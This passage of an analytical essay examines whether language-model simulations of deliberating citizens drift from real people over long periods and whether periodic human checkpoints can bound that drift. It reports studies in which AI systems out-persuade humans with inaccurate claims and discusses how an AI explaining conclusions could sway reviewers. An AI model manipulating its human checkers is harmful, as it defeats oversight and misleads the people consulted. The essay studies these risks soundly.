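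The stronger evidence comes from a test without discussion, in which Jang and colleagues had the same personas speak for three rounds without seeing anyone else's words. In five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same split as after a real exchange. Hearing from the others had some effect, mainly on the one question that divided the personas, but much of the change in opinion happened without it. When the researchers asked for the personas' positions again with no talking in between, 16% of the answers changed, though the groups stayed near an even split. Asking again seems to add random errors that largely cancel out, while the models' monologues push a group toward one side.

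The amount of movement also depended on the prompt. About half of GPT-6-sol's personas changed sides when nothing reminded them of their starting position. Adding one line that restated the position made switching much less common in every model. A designer can therefore make a simulated panel open-minded or stubborn with a single sentence, but cannot tell from the panel alone which setting matches real people.

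Ratings of discussion quality don't reveal the problem either. Two other language models rated the transcripts for how well speakers justified their claims, appealed to the common good and showed respect. The monologues scored at least as well as the discussions. Rooms where nobody changed their mind scored at least as well as the others on everything except appeals to the common good.

Jang and colleagues also compared a simulated deliberation with a real one. In 2017, a South Korean government committee convened a panel of citizens to deliberate on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and surveyed them several times. The researchers built simulated people from 498 real respondents' records from the first survey and ran them through the discussion. The simulated people failed to reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. They also gave too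 little weight to arguments from their peers. All six models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and turning it on might have improved the results.

*DEBATE* (2025) provides a larger human comparison, recording the conversations of 2,788 people in the United States in 697 groups of four, along with each person's private opinion before and after. Members of simulated groups agreed with one another too quickly and too much. Extra training on the human data brought their opinions closer to the real ones. Simulating a whole discussion from the start was harder than continuing from what the real people had said, as would be expected from Ross and Bagnell's account of copying.

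### Does the error settle down in a long conversation?

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They took tasks with a checkable result, such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, and gave the instructions either in one message or piece by piece. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. A model that has not yet heard about the melting may answer three hours, and must then abandon that answer when the last piece arrives. (The correct answer is five.)

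The models' performance fell by 39% on average when the information came in pieces across several messages. The same pieces in a single message gave 95% of the original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop. In their best runs, the models lost only about 16%. Reliability changed more, with good and bad runs of the same conversation differing by about 50 points. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then build on the wrong answer. Restating every piece at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, still well below the 93 it scored with the full instructions.

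Laban and colleagues describe models that make a mistake and do not recover, whereas Dongre and colleagues found that divergence settles at a steady level. These results conflict less than they seem to, because an error that appears early and persists would also look steady from turn to turn. When Laban and colleagues split the same instructions into two to eight pieces, most of the decline in performance had already appeared with two, and further splitting made little difference.

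The bigger disagreement is about what a steady level means. Dongre and colleagues compared each model's next words with those GPT-4.1 would produce given the same conversation. If a model makes a mistaken assumption on turn 2, GPT-4.1 is given that assumption as well and may well continue from it, in which case the measured divergence would be small even though the conversation had gone wrong. GPT-4.1 also received the original goal each time, which should help it detect the mistake, but in Laban and colleagues' tests it kept only 62% of its performance when the instructions came in pieces. Dongre and colleagues' measure is therefore closer to the per-step error b than to the accumulated drift e(n). For a simulated panel, this is like checking whether a real person would agree with the next sentence of the year-60 transcript, but not whether real people would ever have reached that point.

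Their fitted equation supports this reading. Adding 1 to its slope gives the carry-over factor, the share of one turn's error that remains in the next. The slopes without reminders were −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for the larger Llama model and −1.43 for the smaller one, so the carry-over factors are about 0.04, −0.05 and −0.43. Taken literally, almost no error remains after one turn for the first two models, and a bad turn is followed by an unusually good one for the third. But independent random readings around a fixed average would also give a slope of about −1. The data are therefore compatible with strong error correction, but also with a measure in which errors in one turn have no effect on the next.

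Reminders of the goal had mixed effects on these estimates. The steady level fell for two models but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger Llama model. In the separate customer-service conversations, however, that model's average divergence fell by 12%.

By contrast, errors in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test led to more errors unless the model reasoned first, which suggests a carry-over factor above 1. But the two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got lost about as badly as the others. Their answers were a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more unwarranted assumptions. Reasoning seems to help a model ignore its arithmetic slips more than it helps with a misunderstanding of what someone wants.

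Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the drop comes entirely from models misunderstanding what the user means, not from any loss of ability. Their method for dealing with this misunderstanding substantially reduced the loss across several models. That is encouraging for assistants, whose users can say what they meant, but a simulated deliberator has no such user to consult. Part of its task is to work out what the real person would mean by "suffering" or "fairness" after years of thought.

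### From ten turns to a hundred years

These measurements show that a digital twin already differs from its person before it has reflected on anything, so drift in the two-number model should not start at 0, as it did in the earlier examples. An initial error e(0) adds aⁿ × e(0) to the drift after n steps. With a = 0.9 and yearly steps, 99% of it is gone after 44 years. With a = 1 it never fades. With a = 1.05 it grows by a factor of about 130 over a century, so an initial error of just 0.01 would be enough to sever the panel from the real people. Designers can remove some of this error by telling the simulated person what the real one thinks now, but only on the questions they remember to ask.

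The studies also suggest that part of the per-step error has a consistent direction, because the same model pushes every simulated person the same way, but they do not give its size. Peng and colleagues' 0.352 standard deviations and the 29 percentage points for South Korea describe answers at one moment, so nobody can convert them into a value of b per simulated year. The studies of discussion cover too little time to give a yearly rate.

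The conversations that Dongre and colleagues measured ran for about ten turns. In conversations that revealed their instructions gradually, the instructions came in up to eight pieces. A room of six Korean personas produced 18 contributions. If a real person took three minutes over each, the discussion would last just under an hour. A panel working 2,000 hours a year would talk for about 2,000 times as long in its first year, and 200,000 times as long in a century.

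A carry-over factor of 1.0001 per turn would increase an error by 0.1% over ten turns, which no experiment of this kind could detect, but would multiply it by about 22,000 over 100,000 turns. A panel running at the pace of the Korean rooms would reach 100,000 turns in less than three years.

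## Do periodic checkpoints with real people bound the drift?

No short experiment can show that errors will stay small over 100,000 turns, so a designer may prefer to stop the deliberation at intervals and let living people correct it. The procedure is simple:

1. Run the simulated panel for k steps.
2. Pause it and show real people its state: the conclusions so far, the reasons for them, and the questions the panel means to take up next.
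3. Let those people correct the state, the simulated deliberators, or both.
4. Continue from the result for another k steps.

Whether checkpoints with real people bound the drift depends on how much error people remove at each one, how much builds up in between, and whether the people have biases of their own.

### What people can change at a checkpoint

At some checkpoints, people can only accept or reject the panel's result. After a rejection, the panel repeats the last k steps with different random choices until people accept. This removes unlucky runs but not the errors that every run shares. Small errors also get through. Suppose people compare each state with the last one they accepted, and reject it only if it has moved at least 0.15 in the wrong direction. A panel that drifts by 0.10 every ten years will pass every time, and after a century it will have lost all connection with the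 real people.

If people can edit the conclusions, they can correct errors in them immediately, for example by changing "fish have no moral weight" to "we are unsure about fish". But the edits don't change the simulated deliberators, who will introduce new errors at the same rate as before. They may even argue their way back to the old conclusion if the premises behind it are still in the record.

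Retraining uses people's corrections as new examples for the simulated deliberators. It can lower the per-step error b, and perhaps the carry-over factor a, but it does not repair the current state, so a better panel that starts from a false premise can still reach a false conclusion.

People can also return the panel to a state it was in before the mistake. This discards everything since then, including any good ideas, and an unchanged panel may well make the same mistake again, so it works best to retrain the panel as well.

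### When corrections keep up with errors

Suppose people remove a fraction r of the drift at each checkpoint, and let E be the drift that remains just afterwards. Over the next k steps the old error becomes a^k × E, and the panel adds new errors that total

B = b × (1 + a + a² + … + a^(k−1)).

After the next checkpoint, the drift is

E′ = (1 − r) × (a^k × E + B).

This is the two-number model again, with k steps treated as one. The new carry-over factor is (1 − r) × a^k, and drift stays bounded only if this factor is below 1. Drift peaks just before each checkpoint, where it approaches B/(1 − (1 − r) × a^k).

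In the running example with a = 1.05, b = 0.01 and a checkpoint every ten years, a^k is 1.63 and B is 0.126. Drift stays bounded only if people remove more than 39% of the error at each checkpoint. If they remove 80%, the factor is 0.2 × 1.63 = 0.33, and the peak settles near 0.19. If they remove only 20%, the factor is 0.8 × 1.63 = 1.30, and drift grows without limit, passing 1 in year 48, compared with year 37 without checkpoints.

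| Carry-over factor | No checkpoints | 20% removed every ten years | 80% removed every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | levels off at 0.10 | peaks at 0.09 | peaks at 0.07 |
| a = 1, errors in one direction | no limit | peaks at 0.50 | peaks at 0.13 |
| a = 1.05 | no limit | no limit | peaks at 0.19 |

Checkpoints matter most when errors do not fade by themselves. With a = 1, even weak corrections eventually bound the error. Checkpoints also reduce a digital twin's initial error. At a = 1.05, if people remove 80% of the error every ten years, only about 3% of the initial error remains after three decades.

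A bound can still be too high to be useful. If people remove 20% of the error every four years, the factor is 0.97, which satisfies the condition, but the peak approaches 1.56. Checking every two years would lower the peak to 0.17.

The fraction r also depends on k. At the pace of the simulated Korean discussions, a panel would make about 40,000 contributions a year. Reading ten years of them at half a minute each would take over 3,300 hours, so people would have to rely on a summary and could correct only the mistakes they could see in it. Longer gaps let errors grow and probably also make people worse at finding them. Nobody has measured r for a deliberation of this kind, so designers cannot yet say how long a gap is safe.

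### Biased checkers

The calculation assumes that the people at a checkpoint move the panel towards the position the real people would have reached. Suppose instead that they move it towards a position that is a distance c from that one, in the same direction as the panel's errors. The drift after a checkpoint is then (1 − r) times the drift before it, plus r × c.

With c = 0.1 and 80% corrections every ten years, the peak in the a = 1.05 case doubles from 0.19 to 0.38. Yearly checkpoints reduce it to 0.12, but even daily ones could not bring it below 0.10. The panel ends up with the checkers' opinion, just as simulated people without checkpoints end up with the language model's opinion.

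The checkpoints may be biased because the people who have time to take part may differ from everyone else, and because they may be unable to judge conclusions they have not reasoned towards themselves. An AI assistant could help them follow the panel's work, but it could also influence their judgement. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six advanced language models, and found that the models substantially influenced people's opinions. To assess whether such influence is good or bad, their benchmark, DeliberationBench, compares it with the opinion changes in four earlier Deliberative Polls, in which real people discussed policy. If the assistant runs on the same model as the panel, though, the people checking for the model's leanings will be getting advice from an assistant that shares them.

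### Training on the situations the copy reaches

The best-studied version of a retraining checkpoint is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced for programs that imitate an expert. Ordinary behaviour cloning only shows the program situations the expert got into. With DAgger, the expert also says what to do in situations the program gets into:

1. Record the expert and train a first copy.
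2. Let the copy act, and save the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new copy on everything, and repeat.

A racing game shows why this helps. The expert steered a kart around a track floating in space, and the program learned to steer from the screen image. More laps of ordinary demonstration did not help, because they were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a similar test with Super Mario Bros., a program trained only on ordinary demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free.

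After a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T, at least one copy in the sequence satisfies the earlier uTε bound plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest average error any single candidate could achieve on the situations collected, so the guarantee is weak if no candidate can imitate the expert well in them. The bound grows linearly with T if the expert can recover quickly from the copy's mistakes, but in the worst case u is itself proportional to T and the growth is quadratic.

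More recent theory casts doubt on how much of this improvement depends on the expert's continuing help. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that if one of the candidates matches the expert exactly, no method that keeps consulting the expert can in general do better than behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. Foster and colleagues still expect such methods to have advantages in practice, and Song and colleagues' walking experiments with imperfect copies support this. Simulated people are also imperfect copies, so DAgger is likely to help with them.

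For a simulated panel, a real person would read the transcript up to some point in year 60 and write what they would say next. A well-trained panel will learn to do what real people would do in a mistaken position, whether that is arguing their way out of it or settling into it.

The answers would also take a lot of people's time. The kart made five steering decisions a second, so 1,000 of them covered just over three minutes of driving. If catching up on a deliberation and writing a considered reply takes two hours, 1,000 answers take 2,000 hours, a year of full-time work for one person.

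### Keeping human data in the mix

Human answers will be scarce, so developers may be tempted to train each new version of the panel mostly on what the last version wrote. This can cause model collapse, the decline of models trained on the output of earlier models. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. The models got worse at predicting real text and lost rare content first. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was minor.

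Drift can happen even if no model has a bias. Suppose a program draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, and draws the next 100 from the fitted curve. The expected variance falls by 1% each time, so half of it is gone after 69 rounds. Simulated people's opinions already vary too little, and a panel retrained on its own transcripts could lose rare members in the same way, such as the conservative rancher who worries about fish.

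*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compares replacing the training data in each generation with keeping the old data and adding the new output to it. In linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship, the expected squared error under replacement grows in proportion to the number of generations. Under accumulation, it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error of the first generation. This is because the newest batch in generation i is only 1/i of the data, so its random error moves the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to π²/6. Accumulation also avoided collapse in experiments with small language models and with models of images and molecules.

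The guarantee does not cover errors that all go in one direction. If each generation adds a bias of 0.01, the total under accumulation is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no upper limit but grows very slowly. After 100 generations it is about 0.05, compared with 1.00 under replacement.

Later work adds some qualifications. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan et al., 2024) limited each generation to a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data and found that performance declined slowly instead of collapsing. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) analysed regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data and showed that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows. These results are compatible because an error can stay bounded without shrinking to zero.

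Designers should keep the original human data and add to it at each checkpoint. The original interviews alone would tie the panel to what people think today, including views they would give up on reflection. They also contain no responses to the panel's new arguments, so designers need to collect those from real people who have considered the arguments.

### Leike's proposal

Jan Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, described a practical system that combines recorded human deliberation with continuing checks. He led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, but presented the idea as his own and not as a company plan. It builds on the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who learn about an issue, discuss it and reach a decision. The system has four steps:

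1. Collect questions that depend on values, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them with help from AI assistants, and record everything. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences and beliefs that shape their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's background.
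4. For a new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, then combine their views by compromise or by a vote.

Simulated deliberation is meant to answer far more questions than real panels ever could. Leike estimated that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, while one dollar would already buy dozens of hours of simulated deliberation. He imagined a button beside each chatbot answer that users could press to object, which would start a simulated mini-public. If that group disagreed with the chatbot, the case could go to human reviewers and then into the training data.

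To keep the simulations from drifting, developers would keep comparing some of the simulated decisions with those of real people. This only works if the simulated participants are modelled on actual people who can hold the same deliberation. Leike considered agreement with a real mini-public the most relevant measure of success, and also the most expensive. He had less confidence in measuring how well the model predicts the recorded words, because that gives too much weight to incidental phrasing.

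Jang and colleagues ran a test of this sort when they compared a simulated panel with the South Korean panel on nuclear reactors, and the simulated panel failed. However, they had not trained their models on recorded deliberations, which is the main part of Leike's design. The *DEBATE* study did train models on human discussions, and the simulated opinions moved closer to the real ones. The proposal is therefore plausible, but it is unproven even for short discussions.

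Checking a sample works much better for separate questions than for one long deliberation. If real panels repeat 100 of a million simulated decisions and disagree with ten, developers learn that roughly a tenth of all the decisions are probably wrong. One bad decision also doesn't affect the others. In a century-long deliberation, an error in one unchecked decade affects every decade after it.

Leike's system also avoids long reflection almost entirely. He described it as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, a proposed goal for AI based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A full version would have to simulate people changing their minds, which he considered technically difficult. His system is instead meant to represent people's present values, so developers would wait for real people to change their views and then record new deliberations. Leike acknowledged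 that this limits moral progress to human speed. Waiting keeps the simulation close to real people but gives up most of the depth that long deliberation was supposed to provide.

### Participation as a source of legitimacy

Even if a simulation were perfectly accurate, people might object to being governed by its conclusions without having a say. Leike called the lack of real participation a big drawback of his own proposal, because the system relies on complicated technology that most people do not understand. If a decision turned out badly, anyone could read the debate behind it, but no person would have made it and nobody could be held responsible. He wanted real people to remain involved in all important decisions.

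Cooper (2023), in *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology*, argues that existing safety processes do not give language models democratic legitimacy, and that deliberation involving their users is needed. Theorists of deliberative democracy hold that informed discussion helps make a decision legitimate, as *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (2025) explains, but it describes real assemblies as virtually impossible to scale up. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* discusses how broad participation, meaningful discussion and political equality also tend to conflict.

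This argument can justify a checkpoint that does little to reduce drift, and it can also lead to a different design. Someone concerned only with accuracy might choose a few experts who are good at finding mistakes, and stop consulting them once the corrections became small. Legitimacy requires a broader group whose decision counts even when the designers think it is wrong. The group must also understand what it is approving, because people who sign off on a summary they cannot follow have consented to little.

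### Hours and delay

More frequent checkpoints take more of people's time and slow the deliberation. Suppose each checkpoint involves 50 people for 40 hours each and takes a month to organize and hold, which is quick compared with real mini-publics. If each one removes 80% of the error, the results for a simulated century with a = 1.05 are as follows.

| Gap between checkpoints | People's hours | Delay | Peak drift, unbiased checkers | Peak drift, checkers with a bias of 0.1 |
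|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20,000 | 10 months | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 1 year | 200,000 | 8 years | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1 month | 2.4 million | 100 years | 0.001 | 0.10 |

At $300,000 each, checkpoints cost $3 million in total if held every ten years, $30 million if yearly and $360 million if monthly. With biased checkers, moving from yearly to monthly checks costs another $330 million and reduces the peak only from 0.12 to 0.10. It would be better to spend that money on finding less biased checkers, or to hold fewer checkpoints and time them for when the simulation's results are uncertain, if it can detect this.

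Developers could reduce the delay by letting the panel continue while people review its earlier work, then discarding the new work if the reviewers change anything important. This uses extra computation and saves little time if people make corrections at almost every checkpoint. Hiring more people doesn't help much either, because each stretch of thinking has to start from the corrected result of the last. If there is a checkpoint after every simulated month and each one takes a real month, it takes 100 years to simulate a century of deliberation.

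## How can a checkpoint tell drift from learning?

People at a checkpoint can correct only the drift they recognize, and they have not done the thinking that might help them recognize it. Suppose a simulated panel starts by believing that fish have almost no moral weight, and thirty simulated years later concludes that sport fishing should be illegal. The real people might have reached the same view after thirty years, or the panel might have absorbed it from the language model it runs on. Either way, someone who has spent an afternoon on the question sees a surprising conclusion supported by long arguments.

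Reviewers can see how far the panel has moved from its starting point, but nobody can observe how much of that movement is drift and how much is the real people's own change of mind. Restoring the original view removes the drift but also loses the change of mind, while accepting the new view keeps both. Restoring the original view therefore reduces the panel's error only if the drift is larger than the change of mind.

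A compromise can also increase the error. Suppose the real people would have moved by 0.5 and the panel has moved by 0.6 in the same direction, so its drift is 0.1. If reviewers pull the panel 80% of the way back, it ends up 0.12 from the start, which is 0.38 short of where the real people would be. The correction has almost quadrupled the error. These reviewers are biased toward the starting views by the full amount the real people would have moved, so their bias grows for as long as the real people would have gone on learning.

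### How far a weekend of discussion moves people

Real deliberation can change opinions a great deal in a short time. A Deliberative Poll surveys a random sample of the public, gives them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then surveys them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on one called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The participants considered 47 policy proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. An advisory committee with varied views checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor) in confidential questionnaires before and after. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions over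 roughly the same period, without briefings or discussions.

| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 7.9 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.6 → 6.1 | 8.7 → 9.3 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |

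*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that Republicans and Democrats moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that most divided the parties. The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while the control group barely changed. On average, participants moved to the left in four of the five policy areas and to the right on the economy.

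A Republican in the control group, whose own views had not changed, would see that a policy she favors had lost almost half its support among people like her in four days. She might reasonably suspect that slanted briefings or pushy moderators caused the change. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, but people who had been influenced without noticing would give the same answer. A Democrat in the control group could have similar suspicions about the economic results.

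She couldn't tell drift from learning by the direction of the shift either. The simulated Republicans in Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates also gave up much of their position, because of the language model's own leanings.

### Taking fresh people through the reasoning

One remedy is to find people who have not heard the panel's conclusion, take them through the arguments that led to it, and see whether they reach it too. If they do, the conclusion is at least one that real people can reach from their current views.

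Giving the fresh people a summary would probably not be enough. Fishkin and colleagues note that when organizers of earlier Deliberative Polls separated the information from the discussion, people who received only the information changed their minds little or not at all. A group that only reads the arguments could therefore reject a sound conclusion that it would have accepted after discussion. But discussion takes days, and a panel that makes 40,000 contributions a year produces far more argument than anyone could discuss. So an AI system will probably have to choose which arguments the fresh people hear and in what order.

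This is risky because an AI system may be able to persuade people of the conclusion whether or not it is right. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell people which kind of partner they had, and they measured each shift in agreement against the effect of a chat about a neutral topic.

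Randomly chosen members of the public shifted opinions by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and preparing for about eight paid hours. The AI systems shifted them by about 13 points. Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups who talked to humans. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

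The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, they made about 12, and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People also had almost no sense of when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with their feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

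Reviewers' agreement at a checkpoint may therefore be very weak evidence if they have just heard an explanation of the conclusion. Suppose half of a panel's surprising conclusions are sound. If reviewers accept 80% of the sound ones and 70% of the corrupted ones, a conclusion they accept has a 53% chance of being sound, barely above the 50% it had before review. If they accept only 20% of the corrupted ones, the chance is 80%. Designers could roughly estimate the gap between the two acceptance rates by giving a second group an equally long and polished case for a conclusion that the panel considered and rejected. If both groups are convinced, their agreement comes from the explanations rather than the merits of the conclusions.

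The danger is probably smaller at a well-run checkpoint than in the experiments, where the AI systems had instructions to persuade and nobody argued the other side. An assistant could instead present both sides to a group that also hears from human critics. Slowing the assistant down would also help, but only partly, because the practised debaters still shifted opinions by 9.7 points at human speed.

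A harder problem remains even if an AI is instructed to be neutral, because its choice of explanation can determine people's answers. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, imagines an AI that can predict that people will answer a question differently depending on how it explains the question. Carlsmith thinks people do not yet understand well where legitimate influence ends and manipulation begins. Brainwashing is clearly illegitimate, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify.

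Some conclusions may also be impossible to explain. In another of Carlsmith's thought experiments, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy shows him its ideal world, which is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It can only tell him that this is a bit like happiness. He could choose a world of happy puppies instead, but his enhanced self says that would be a terrible mistake, and he has no way to check.

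### Comparing the panel with people who have gone part of the way

Real people can deliberate for a weekend, a month or perhaps a year. Designers could give a real group and a simulated one the same question and compare their positions at the same stage. This measures how views change directly, at least for the early part of a long simulation, without relying on anyone's judgement of a finished argument.

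America in One Room suggests a second comparison, between people who deliberate and people who don't. Its control group, which didn't deliberate, hardly changed its opinions. In the Korean simulations, by contrast, most of the models ended up with nearly the same split of opinion whether the simulated people talked to one another or only to themselves. Such movement is probably drift, because discussion seems to matter much more among real people. The comparison is not exact, since the American control group only filled in questionnaires, while the simulated people produced three rounds of monologue. A fairer test would have real people write out their thoughts alone for three rounds.

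People who have deliberated for a while should also make better reviewers. If the real people would eventually move by 0.5 and a month of discussion has moved the reviewers by 0.2, their bias has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. They will still resist changes beyond that point, but they will no longer mistake the first 0.2 for corruption.

This remedy takes a lot of human labor and covers only the early years. Fifty people deliberating full time for a year would need 100,000 hours to provide a comparison for 1% of a simulated century. A simulated panel that matches them for that year may still diverge from them in year 10, when it begins to discuss questions the real group never reached.

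### Endorsement by the earlier and the later person

Another test requires the person's approval both before and after the process. The earlier person says whether they would trust this way of thinking, and the later person says whether the change was an improvement.

A person's later approval of a change in their views is weak evidence by itself that the change was learning. Carlsmith points out that anyone able to brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you believe the brainwashing had shown you the truth. His subtler example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel will consider it brainwashing, but after reading it will think it taught them something.

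Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, sees this weakness in any reflection that stops once it satisfies its own standard. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, he describes someone who resolves conflicts among their moral beliefs until they no longer want to change anything. This stopping rule doesn't refer to the values they began with, so a horrible result passes if it is stable. Errors make this more likely, because a process that reaches a stable state by mistake stays there. For example, someone struggling to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom could make the problem much easier by dropping either value, and the lost value would be unlikely to return. A panel could similarly end a long argument about fishing by ceasing to care about fishing communities, and be satisfied afterwards.

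Requiring the earlier person's approval avoids this fault, but it can block learning. Many of the Republicans who went to Dallas would presumably have refused in advance to endorse admitting more refugees. They could still have agreed to spend a weekend in balanced discussion and accepted that their views might change. The forward-looking test therefore works better when the earlier person is asked to approve the method rather than the conclusion.

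Over a long deliberation, however, the method is likely to change too, as Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, argued in a discussion with Christiano. Dai expected ideal deliberators to spend a long time exploring alternatives before adopting rules for their further thinking, and then to adopt rules that let them back out or write new ones. A simulation might therefore not have definite rules to follow. Suppose a panel decides in year 10 to rely less on its intuitions about particular cases. Real people might well do the same, but so might a corrupted panel that finds those intuitions inconvenient. Changes of method should be less frequent than changes of opinion, so designers could ask living people to approve each one. But the reviewers would then face the original dilemma about methods instead of opinions.

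The result also depends on when the later person answers. Fishkin and colleagues surveyed both groups from America in One Room again in July 2020, ten months after the event. The participants' policy views had moved much of the way back, and the remaining change disappeared when compared with the control group. Yet in the autumn the participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group, so the event's effects had not all faded.

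Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversal does not undermine the original judgements, because the purpose was to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh, before memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources. That is a good answer for a public consultation, but it means a checkpoint has to question the later person straight after the deliberation, when any improper influence is also strongest. Waiting to see what lasts would not separate learning from manipulation, because persuasion fades too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

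Requiring both approvals is still better than requiring one. It rules out changes that the later person regrets and methods that the earlier person would never have agreed to. It fails when people approve a method in good faith and the method distorts their judgment so that they approve the result too.

### Limiting the distance from the starting point

Armstrong lists staying close to the starting point as one possible remedy. A checkpoint could reject any conclusion more than a distance d from the panel's original view. Reviewers can measure this distance without judging any arguments. If the real people change their minds by L, the panel's error is at most L + d, and at least L − d when L is larger than d. If d is 0.15 and L is 0.5, for example, the panel is wrong by at least 0.35.

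The results from Dallas show how hard it is to choose d. A limit of two points on the ten-point scale would have ruled out the Republicans' average shifts on refugees and on sending undocumented immigrants home, which took only one weekend. A limit loose enough to allow a century of learning would also allow a great deal of drift. Applying the limit separately at each checkpoint does not help, because small shifts can add up to a shift of any size.

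A reader of Armstrong's post suggested a different limit, that resolving an inconsistency should never make a person's morality less complex. Armstrong replied that he had once proposed something similar. This rule would catch a panel that had discarded half its values to make the rest consistent. Another reader offered the counterexample of someone who applies different moral rules to different races. Adopting a single set of rules for everyone would make that person's morality simpler, and most people would call it progress. The loss of a value is therefore a good reason for reviewers to look closely at a conclusion, but not enough to reject it.

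It makes more sense to limit a simulated panel's actions than its beliefs. The panel could conclude that sport fishing is wrong, but it would have to wait until real people had worked through the argument before recommending a ban.

### Is it enough to catch gross corruption?

These remedies may be too demanding, because there may be no single correct conclusion to protect. Carlsmith doubts that there is one right way to extend our existing moral practices to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, even within a single system of values. Elsewhere he argues that even with complete information, a person could end up with different values depending on what they read or experienced first. People's views about how they ought to reflect may also conflict, and choosing a procedure to resolve that conflict raises the same question.

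His possible idealized selves may disagree widely, but he expects none of the plausible ones to want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible. On this view, the real people's r(n) is a wide range that still excludes a great deal, and a checkpoint only has to detect when the panel is far outside it. Christiano gave Dai a related answer, that an aligned AI need not share the conclusions people would reach on reflection, as long as it is competent and helps them stay in control while they reflect in whatever way they prefer.

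Gross failures are also easier to recognize. Carlsmith observes that we don't need sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI should not kill everyone or lie about its motives. People get subtler philosophical questions wrong all the time, sometimes with considerable harm. He thinks such mistakes threaten humanity's future only when they set it more permanently on the wrong path.

Whether that is good enough depends on how the conclusions are used in the meantime. In the running example with a = 1.05 and a checkpoint every ten years, reviewers who notice only drift above 0.5 would approve the panel in year 20, when its drift is 0.33, and catch the problem in year 30, when its drift is 0.66. If the panel has been advising people who can change course, they can undo at least some of the damage. But if the AI's permanent goal was set in year 20, as a definition like Christiano's 2012 proposal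 would allow, catching the error in year 30 is too late. Carlsmith does not think developers should try to build AIs whose values on reflection have to be exactly right.

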